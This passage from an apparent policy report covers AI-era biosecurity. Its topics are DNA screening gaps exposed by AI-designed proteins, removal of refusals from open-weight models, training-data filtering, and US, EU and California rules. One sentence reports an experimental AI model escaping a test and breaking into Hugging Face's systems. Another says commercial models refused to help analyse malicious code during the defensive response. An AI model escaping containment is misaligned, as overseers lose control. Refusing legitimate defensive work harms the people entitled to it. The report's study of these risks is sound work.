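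An average repaired tool therefore still passed about 21,000 of the 76,000 designs. Even if every design had been in the likely group, a 3% miss rate would account for only about 2,300 misses, so roughly nine in ten of the misses must have been designs predicted to be less likely to work. This is reassuring if the predictions are good. But the team never made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs, flagged or missed, would have been harmful.

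These percentages don't measure false alarms. A tool that flagged every order would catch all the dangerous ones but would be useless to a supplier, whose staff have to investigate each flag.

The same kind of design got past many of the tools even though they came from different makers, so this was largely a common-mode failure. The repair was also incomplete, as Ticong reports that most but not all of the software makers issued upgrades. Microsoft says the patches have been "adopted globally", which could mean that suppliers in many countries use them, but not necessarily every supplier.

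The repair may not last, either. Comments gathered by Science Media Centre Spain describe the improvements as effective in the cases tested but not a general solution. Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS, expects more disclosures of this kind as AI tools improve. Diggans would like the study repeated every six months, since its design tools were already two years old when the results came out. Integrated DNA Technologies concluded that screening software needs continuous checking against new designs.

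Diggans also pointed out that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, so the repair closed the gap while few, if any, attackers were using it. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, objected that focusing on software flaws could distract from states' secret weapons programmes. Screening commercial orders would do little against a state that can make its own DNA.

### Who may see the withheld data

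The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about publication. Some wanted full disclosure so that other scientists could check and extend the work, while others warned of information hazards. *Science*'s peer reviewers then asked for some of the details the team had held back.

The solution was to publish most of the study and let IBBIS control access to the rest. Alexanian describes three tiers of withheld material: the designed sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged, and the computer code. For each item, the team asked whether releasing it would make harm easier. This let them publish much more than they had in 2024.

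A researcher who wants the withheld material gives IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS intends most genuine researchers to get access. An applicant without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one, and anyone IBBIS rejects receives the reasons and can challenge them.

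Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. Under the rules, material can become public once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. To Microsoft's knowledge, this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) calls IBBIS a neutral third party. IBBIS is more independent than Microsoft would be, but Alexanian co-wrote the study and Microsoft pays for the scheme. IBBIS also offers its own screening software, so some applicants may want the data to build a competing tool. IBBIS could address doubts about its neutrality by regularly publishing how many requests it approves and refuses, and why.

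The Spanish comments treat the decision to withhold the software as further evidence that this kind of defence is weak. A defence that fails once attackers can study it is indeed fragile, but Alexanian's main concern was that ready-made designs and code would save an attacker work. That would be a good reason to withhold them no matter how strong the screening software was.

### How far the method suits chatbots

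This repair is easier to measure than most because the team ran a common set of sequences through several makers' tools before and after the changes. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, says its members' exchanges have improved their safeguards but gives no figures. SecureBio's repeated test of GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to this kind of before-and-after comparison, but it covered only one company's model.

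If software makers use a shared test set to adjust their tools, their scores on it will overstate how well the tools work. The team reduced this risk by moving from one toxin to 72 proteins, but the test set was still fixed, whereas a real attacker could keep trying new designs.

Chatbots are harder to test in this way. A DNA sequence is a fixed string of letters that screening software either flags or passes. A chatbot's user can reword a question, ask for clarification or spread a project over several weeks, and an expert has to judge whether the answers would help. Safeguards also differ between products, so a result for Anthropic's Fable is weak evidence about Mythos.

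Chatbot safeguards can also change within weeks, so a detection rate measured in July 2026 would have been out of date after Anthropic updated Fable that August. Developers could still copy much of the method by having an outside body run the same secret questions on several companies' products and repeat them after each major repair. Access tiers like IBBIS's could let other researchers check the results without making the questions public.

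Experts disagree about whether protein-design tools should have safeguards too. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants protections built into them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a way to control who can use such tools. Wittmann doubts that safeguards inside the model can provide most of the protection, because the same ability can produce a medicine or a toxin, and a protein doesn't reveal its designer's purpose. He wants more of the safeguards to be in the wider system, with many lines of defence, though he gave no details. Diggans named customer checks as one important practice. The two approaches are compatible, but Wittmann's point is a strong reason to keep a check at the supplier, where staff can ask what the DNA is for.

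### Suppliers that do not screen

Better screening software helps only when suppliers use it, and some suppliers do not screen at all. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* described most screening as voluntary and unevenly applied.

Even suppliers that screen may do it badly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies, including 12 IGSC members, were willing to fill orders connected with a regulated virus. The consortium called the test misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had screened them correctly. Both accounts could be accurate. A supplier may reasonably trust a famous university, but the test is then weak evidence of how it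 would treat an unknown customer.

IBBIS and SecureDNA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab, offer free screening software, so the price of a tool need not stop any supplier from screening. The larger expense is paying experts to investigate flagged orders, which takes up a greater share of each sale as DNA gets cheaper. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* also identifies cost as a major barrier. Careful suppliers therefore compete against companies that save money by checking less, and a rule that applied to all suppliers would remove that advantage.

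Suppliers also lack a common standard for which sequences to flag. In 2024 an industry working group became the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which aims to agree on which sequences are dangerous and to build shared test data. According to Epstein and colleagues, it had published a plan but no test set or standard. Without a common standard, two suppliers could both claim to screen every order and still flag different ones.

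### American screening rules and the Senate bill

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. A framework published in September 2024 tied screening to federal research funding. From 26 April 2025, federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the rules. The Department of Homeland Security was also supposed to develop stress tests for screening systems, which could have made projects like Microsoft's routine. It had not produced them when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

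In May 2025 Trump withdrew the framework as well. His new order called for a replacement by August and a plan by November to extend screening beyond federally funded research. Neither had appeared when Epstein and colleagues wrote their review, published in June 2026. They found that some researchers no longer knew whether the 2023 guidance still applied.

A bipartisan bill would replace this uncertainty with binding rules. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require companies that sell synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines in the United States to screen for dangerous sequences and check that their customers are legitimate. The Commerce Department would maintain the official list of those sequences, so suppliers would no longer have to decide separately what counts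 as dangerous.

According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, suppliers would also face audits, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies and other organisations. Under the 2024 framework, by contrast, suppliers vouched for themselves. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill and noted that many leading American biotech companies already meet its standards. The bill would therefore require the most from suppliers with the weakest screening, where improvement would do the most good.

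The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. An undated tracking page by the American Institute of Physics lists no action beyond the bill's introduction. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the National Institutes of Health could act sooner by making screening a condition of its grants. The agency provides most federal funding for life sciences research, so almost every supplier would probably comply to keep grant recipients as customers.

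Experts still disagree about how urgent such rules are. Some regard screening requirements as largely for show, because universities already oversee their own laboratories. Others think clear rules would protect the DNA industry from liability, or fear that AI will let many more people attempt something catastrophic. The argument from university oversight is persuasive for established universities but does not apply to buyers who work outside them.

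Britain issued screening guidance in October 2024, and the EU Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would legally require checks on orders and customers. If both the American bill and the European act passed, suppliers in two of the largest markets would have to screen, but a customer elsewhere might still find a supplier that does not screen.

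## Open-weight models and developers outside the arrangements

If a careful AI developer refuses to help someone, that person can look for another model, much as a customer can look for a DNA supplier that does not screen orders. Open-weight models suit this purpose because their developers cannot see who is using them. Some companies that release such models, including OpenAI and Amazon, belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, is not a member and is not one of the five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest general test scores of any open-weight model.

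### Why filters and bans protect only hosted models

Developers run their filters, account monitoring and bans on their own systems, so someone who downloads a model's files gets the model without these safeguards. The developer can't see what that person asks or fix flaws in copies that people already have.

Refusal training is part of an open-weight model's files, but anyone who has the files can undo it. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, describes a pilot test of open and closed models by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. In the test, open-weight models that people had altered to stop them refusing had almost no guardrails left.

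Some open-weight models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, from which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Many people therefore use such models through Moonshot's app or a hosting company, either of which can add filters and ban users. A banned user can switch to another host or rent hardware, so these measures work best against people with little money or technical skill.

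### What a developer can do before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to do most of its safety work before release. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model could do after someone has altered it, or delay or withhold the release.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, as a determined attacker might. OpenAI reported that, in testing, even these versions stayed below the level at which its own policy calls for stronger protections. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and the company adopted many of their recommendations.

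This test suits an open-weight model, because testing the normal version would partly measure refusals that somebody can remove. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the threshold itself, and a review of its method is a weaker check than an independent repeat of the tests. The result can also become outdated, because attackers may have better techniques in two years and OpenAI cannot update the copies they downloaded in 2025.

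Reflection, an American start-up, used a different standard for its first open-weight model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological risk as "Limited", which means that Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The public record for the three releases differs considerably:

| Model | Material the developer removed from training | Published biological testing | Standard for release |
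|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Worst-case altered versions, with outside review of the method | OpenAI's own danger threshold |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Cyberattack material | None found | Staying behind leading closed models in cyber ability |
| Beam (November 2026) | Personal data and sexual content, with filters for individual harms planned for later models | Tests of knowledge, refusals and work with biological tools | No material added risk compared with similar open models |

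Reflection's standard is reasonable for a single release, since a model that adds nothing new can do little extra harm. But over many releases, it lets the biological capabilities of open models rise steadily. Suppose each developer's rule allows a new model to score up to three points above the best existing open model on a biology test. After ten releases, open models could be 30 points better, although no developer had broken its own rule. A fixed threshold such as OpenAI's avoids this problem, provided the company does not raise it when a model gets close.

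The simplest measure is to delay publishing a model's weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own services for 12 days before publishing the weights, and planned an 11-day gap for K3. A gap of that length gives outsiders time to run automated tests while the developer can still decide not to release the weights, but it is much too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

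An attacker cannot uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project between EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and UK AISI. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

The filter worked in two stages. It first checked every document against a list of keywords, and more than 90% passed without further review. The rest went to a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to separate worrying material from general biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword check flagged, about 8% of the total.

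The filtered models did much worse on a public test that uses harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps. Filtering was therefore more than ten times as durable as the alternatives, though it could still fail against someone with enough data and computing power.

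O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and that none of the defences they tested withstood every combination of attacks. Filtering therefore removes the model as a source of dangerous knowledge, but the model can still give some help to someone who already has that knowledge, so filtering should hinder novices more than experts.

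The study also does not establish how much useful biology a model loses through filtering. Trusted access cannot restore that knowledge, because a filtered model lacks it for every user, including vetted vaccine researchers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions an alternative technique that could produce two models, one with the sensitive ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. A developer could then publish only the second.

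Filtering may also be less effective in much larger models, which might piece together the missing knowledge. The models in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's total. The protein study cites research from 2026 in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, but the largest of those had only 1.8 billion parameters. The pattern may not hold for a model more than a thousand times as big.

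Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering their training data. The protein study gives the examples of Evo 2, which was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and ESM3-open, which was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers later restored some of the sensitive abilities in Evo 2. That result alone does not show that the filter failed, because nobody knows how capable the model would have been without it. A filter is still useful if an attacker needs months to regain an ability.

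### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, whose score was level with that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

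These figures come from an index of general ability and do not measure biological ability. A model could be three months behind overall but much further behind, or not behind at all, in virology. The figures are still a reason to check K3.1 Pro's biological ability, because it is now about as capable in general as the model underlying Fable 5.1, which has reached the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds.

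Moonshot did take precautions against hacking. It noticed that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this ability to security material in its general training data and practice tasks. It removed that material from both before the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

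Moonshot also trained a version of the model without these cuts to measure their effect. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The older K3 had solved 33.3%. The uncut version therefore gained about 57 points over K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison even though it suggests that the precaution had a modest effect.

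Timing is one likely reason for the small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start.

Moonshot does not appear to have announced any comparable step for biology. Maier's detailed account of the launch post describes only the cyber measures, and press reports mention no others. The company may have filtered biological material or tested for biological risk without saying so publicly. Outside tests have found refusals in the K3 series unreliable, so relying on them instead would be unwise.

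Moonshot's reason for releasing the model would also be weaker if applied to biology. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, and Moonshot points out that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the public cannot freely use all of a closed model's capabilities. An open model that only matched Fable in biology would give everyone the answers that Anthropic reserves for vetted scientists.

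### Testing a model without an agreement

Governments can test a model whose developer has not signed any agreement. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the hosted model and ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted it.

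K3 was the most capable open-weight model the evaluators had tested at cyberattacks, but it was well behind the leading closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes produced a result in only a week and published it before the weights were due to be released, when a developer could still act on a warning. But neither institute has described any help from Moonshot, and nothing public suggests that the assessment affected the release. The testers also lacked the inside access that made the work with OpenAI and Anthropic productive in 2025. Inside access matters less once the weights are public, because a government can then run and alter the model on its own computers for as long as it likes.

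No government appears to have published a similar assessment of K3 or K3.1 Pro in biology. CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber, software engineering, general science and mathematics. AISI said in July that it would test K3 further after the weights came out, but that plan was also for cyber abilities. The institutes may have done biological tests privately.

Private testers have published a little more. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models, including K3, on 200 questions written for SecureBio about routine laboratory biology. K3 scored highest, at 59.3%, and Beam scored 48.5%. SecureBio reports that 33% is enough to beat the median expert. In August, Anzen Research included a public set of biology questions in a small audit of K3, but many were too easy to distinguish between the comparison models.

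These results show that K3 can answer many ordinary biology questions, but not how much it would help a novice make a weapon. A public report from UK AISI and CAISI could address that better than another knowledge test. The institutes could limit the risk of helping an attacker by stating only whether an open model had crossed a defined threshold, without describing the tasks.

### What open models offer

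Withholding weights has drawbacks for legitimate users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Neither could easily have rented what they needed from a large AI company. Open models are also cheaper, and a hospital or laboratory can run one without sending confidential data to anyone.

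Open-weight models also help with security. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Biologists whose legitimate questions trigger a filter could also need an open-weight model.

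Research on safeguards also depends on open models. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study what filtering does inside a model, which outsiders can't do with Claude or ChatGPT. None of these benefits requires a model to contain information on how to make a biological weapon. They are a good reason to publish weights, but they do little to justify publishing them without first filtering or testing for biological risk.

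### Whether one unprotected model makes other safeguards pointless

Blocking biology questions may seem pointless for Anthropic or OpenAI if anyone can download a capable model with no working safeguards, like the fourth model in the earlier invented example. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the broader argument to Hall that restrictions on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining comparable models.

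The objection depends on two quantities. Let s be the share of blocked users who move to the open model, and r the help they get there as a fraction of what the closed model would have given them. The share of the closed model's protection that survives is then

1 − s × r

If everyone switches to an open model that is just as good, no protection remains. If 80% switch and get 70% as much help, 44% of the protection remains (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how many people would switch or how much help they would get for biology.

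Anthropic's five cases suggest that switching is common but not universal. The platform in the first case sent refused requests elsewhere, as the objection predicts, but the bird flu researcher stayed with Claude's weaker models. People stay with a product for reasons such as habit and convenience. While they stay, the developer can notice them. Anthropic would not have learned of any of the five cases if the scientists had used private copies of an open model.

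The value of r depends on the task. An older model may answer a simple question as well as a new one, so a filter on the new model adds little. But if only the newest models can do a task, an open model three months behind cannot help with it. The gap therefore protects much better against the creation of new weapons, Anthropic's higher threshold, than against help with known weapons, where open models may already be close.

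Mozilla estimates the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, while Raschka found that several major open releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. Three or four months is enough time to retrain a classifier or patch DNA screening software, but not to run a laboratory trial, publish the results and pass a law in response. The gap also only delays the problem, because a downloaded model stays available permanently.

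Defenders can use the extra time only if they know which abilities to prepare for. A closed developer that finds a new biological ability in its own model effectively has a few months' notice that open models will have it too. It could immediately tell vaccine researchers, DNA suppliers and governments, and give them early access through programmes such as Rosalind Biodefense.

Barriers outside AI, such as DNA screening and the difficulty of laboratory work, remain whichever model an attacker uses. Active Site's trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit, but current open models are much stronger, so the result is less reassuring about them.

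The objection has some force against very broad filters. If a free model answers a routine question equally well, blocking that question at Anthropic inconveniences honest scientists and prevents almost no misuse. But developers should apply this reasoning cautiously, because if closed developers relaxed their filters whenever an open model caught up, and open developers released anything that closed models already offered, each group would keep giving the other a reason to allow more.

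### Helping developers outside the arrangements

The developers that most need help with their safeguards are also the hardest to reach. The Frontier Model Forum's planned trial with non-members could give some of them private warnings. But American companies would probably hesitate to send working jailbreaks to Moonshot, which Constantin notes the White House accused in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Jailbreak warnings are also of limited use to a company whose customers can remove the refusals themselves.

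Published methods avoid this problem because nobody has to trust the recipient. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, and any developer can use it without joining an arrangement. The filter is also inexpensive, so developers have one less reason not to try it. Tests can spread in the same way. Reflection evaluated Beam with several of SecureBio's tests, including the virology test that the Forum's research fund helped pay for.

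Developers still need a reason to use these safeguards. Filtering may lower a model's scores on biology tests that customers care about, and a company that filters gains no commercial advantage if its rivals do not. Moonshot's cyber measures suggest that some developers will voluntarily accept a small loss. Customers and hosting companies could encourage the same for biology by asking for a model's test results before and after the safeguards are applied, as Moonshot published for hacking.

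## Laws and agreements that ask companies to test and share

Governments can require developers to test their safeguards, while customers can only ask. So far the US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary requests, while California, New York and the European Union have passed binding laws. Most of these laws and agreements call for a company to examine its own models and keep records, but they do much less to get companies to share what they learn with each other.

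### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

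1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

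This structure addresses a weakness, since the people who build a filter are often the only ones who judge it. It also lets an auditor reach directors, who can overrule a manager in a hurry to release a model. But the reports go to the company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them or send them to the government, and no deadline for fixing problems.

The third layer could also mean different things in practice. One auditor might confirm that a biology classifier runs on every conversation, while another might spend weeks trying to defeat it. Only the second would be likely to find a universal jailbreak. The accord leaves the choice largely to the companies. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and nobody can force companies to carry out even the easier audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

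The signatories disagreed on how much they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows its measures to be made into laws or regulations later.

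The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Four of the six already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI and Nvidia are not members. xAI made one of the two models that FAR.AI broke in its July comparison, so it could benefit from contact with rivals whose models are better protected. However, an agreement to discuss standards does not oblige any company to disclose a flaw. Microsoft and Amazon, which are Forum members, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

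### The June order on early access

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, had already asked companies for early access to their models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

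Biology does not appear in the order, so a model that was exceptionally good at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. This omission is one of the main criticisms in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. CAISI's separate testing agreements do cover biology, but those are voluntary too.

The White House finalised the detailed framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's subject as hacking, in line with the order. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s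 New De Facto AI* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters for UK AISI, which was reportedly going to lose access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. No public evidence connects the framework with the reported loss of access, but a connection can't be ruled out while the framework is secret.

It is also debatable how voluntary the scheme is. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the decision, and officials used no formal test or agreed threshold. After seeing this, Anthropic's rivals may not feel free to decline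 a request for access. Just Security is more favourable to the order. It calls the government's cyber benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing models but regrets that the review is not binding. The June withdrawal is a good argument for such a benchmark, because without one a company cannot know in advance what will get its model pulled.

One part of the order creates something close to a shared safeguard. It tells the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to find and confirm software flaws, decide which are most urgent, and coordinate the distribution of patches, so that one organisation's discovery can protect many others. But it covers flaws in ordinary software, and there is no equivalent for jailbreaks of biological filters.

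### The European Code and California's law

The EU AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the EU published a Code of Practice that gives companies one way to show they comply. Signing is optional, and Meta declined at the time, but companies that do not sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess certain risks, including chemical and biological weapons. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties with fines.

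Under the Code, a signatory must normally have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test its model. It can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluators. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, which includes how it assessed the risks and why it considers them acceptable.

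California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and issue a public report on each new model. They must also describe any use of outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish a safety protocol and keep detailed test results.

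| | White House Accord | June order | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Voluntary for developers | Optional route to meeting a binding law | Binding |
| Must outsiders test? | Promised, but unenforceable | No, and the tests cover only cyber abilities | Usually | No |
| Who receives the results? | A committee of the company's board | The federal government | The EU's AI Office | The public, in the company's own words |
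| Must companies report incidents? | Only within the company | No | Yes, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Can another developer learn from the report? | Only if companies choose to discuss it | If officials decide to share an assessment | No right to see it | Through anonymised annual summaries, due from 2027 |

The last row is the weakest. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak of one company's biology filter, the company repairs it within a week, and nobody is hurt. In California, the company would probably not have to report it, because the definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers actual injury, and the main exception is for a model that deceives its developer. The European definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, though the company might have to update its report to the AI Office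 if the flaw undermined its case for releasing the model. The accord would bring the flaw to the board's attention, and the June order would not apply. A rival with the same flaw would not be told unless the first company chose to share the finding, for example through the Frontier Model Forum.

A revenue threshold also exempts start-ups that have modest sales but can publish the weights of a capable model. The exemption spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but the earlier example of three developers suggested that the weakest protections matter most.

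SB 53 may not survive in its present form. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it considers an undue burden on AI companies. An earlier attempt to impose a ten-year ban on such state laws failed in the Senate, 99 to 1. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would accept a single national standard if it protected the public at least as well as the laws of California and New York. Overriding those laws without replacing them would leave the United States with no compulsory safety rules for AI models.

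### Agreeing in advance on when to act

All four instruments largely let companies decide how much biological risk is too much. Panjabi wants governments and companies to agree beforehand on observable triggers and the response to each, a view he bases on his time at the White House. In 2023 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting. Officials had already agreed that the warning sign would be sustained spread between people, and emergency-room records from the area showed no unexpected rise in cases. The rule made officials less likely to miss a real emergency or declare a false one.

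Panjabi proposes two triggers besides evidence that AI has helped a non-expert solve an expert's laboratory problem. The first is an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, placed with a DNA supplier or sent to an automated laboratory. He pairs this trigger with watermarks and tracing tools for biological design software. The second is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. That proof should lead to wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA machines. He does not count a model answering a dangerous question as a trigger, because turning an answer into a weapon takes further steps.

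A recent disagreement shows why agreed thresholds would help. Panjabi notes that Bill Gates warned in September that AI had crossed several thresholds this year, including one for biological attacks. A month earlier, Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on the subject from the research organisation RAND, had told Owens for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Both could be right, because nobody has defined these thresholds.

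Panjabi's triggers need more work before anyone could use them. "Substantially reduced" has no numerical threshold, and measuring it would take a laboratory trial lasting months. The action he pairs with his second trigger would have to come first, because a supplier may not be able to tell that AI designed a sequence unless the design software has marked it. The bird flu decision relied on hospital data that officials could get quickly, whereas AI companies hold most of the evidence about how people use their models. A trigger that only one company can observe will not work unless that company has to report it.

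*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) sets out an "if-then" framework that matches hazardous capabilities to policy responses. It covers specialised biological software, not general chatbots.

### What the Belfer report would make compulsory

*Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, proposes writing much of the present voluntary system into law. A developer whose model crossed set thresholds would have to test it for biological and chemical misuse before release and again after major updates, and keep the results. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI the power to define those thresholds, red-team models, review companies' internal procedures and impose fines. Others would have to be able to reproduce the evaluations, so a company could not simply vouch for itself.

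They would also regulate models below a general computing threshold if those models had worrying biological abilities or had been trained on biological data. This seems sensible. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which reviewed about 370 biological models and found that fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented any safeguards.

Of the report's proposals, incident reporting would do the most for sharing. Developers, cloud providers and research institutions would have to report safeguard failures, evidence of malicious use and newly demonstrated dangerous capabilities, so a serious jailbreak could qualify before anyone was hurt. The government would keep the reports in a secure database and send Congress anonymised lessons. The report also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum coordinate a trusted access programme covering several companies' most advanced biological models,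 which no existing law or agreement calls for.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose rewarding firms that exceed the minimum with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits. They would also require firms to meet the minimum to receive federal contracts and grants. Agencies could start imposing this requirement without waiting for Congress, but it would have little effect on a foreign developer that sells nothing to the US government.

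The plan would require a lot of work from CAISI, which is already short of money and staff. The report proposes special hiring rules and a unit where intelligence officers and AI specialists would work together. Without funding for these, new legal powers would mostly leave CAISI with a backlog of unread reports.

### The case against compulsion

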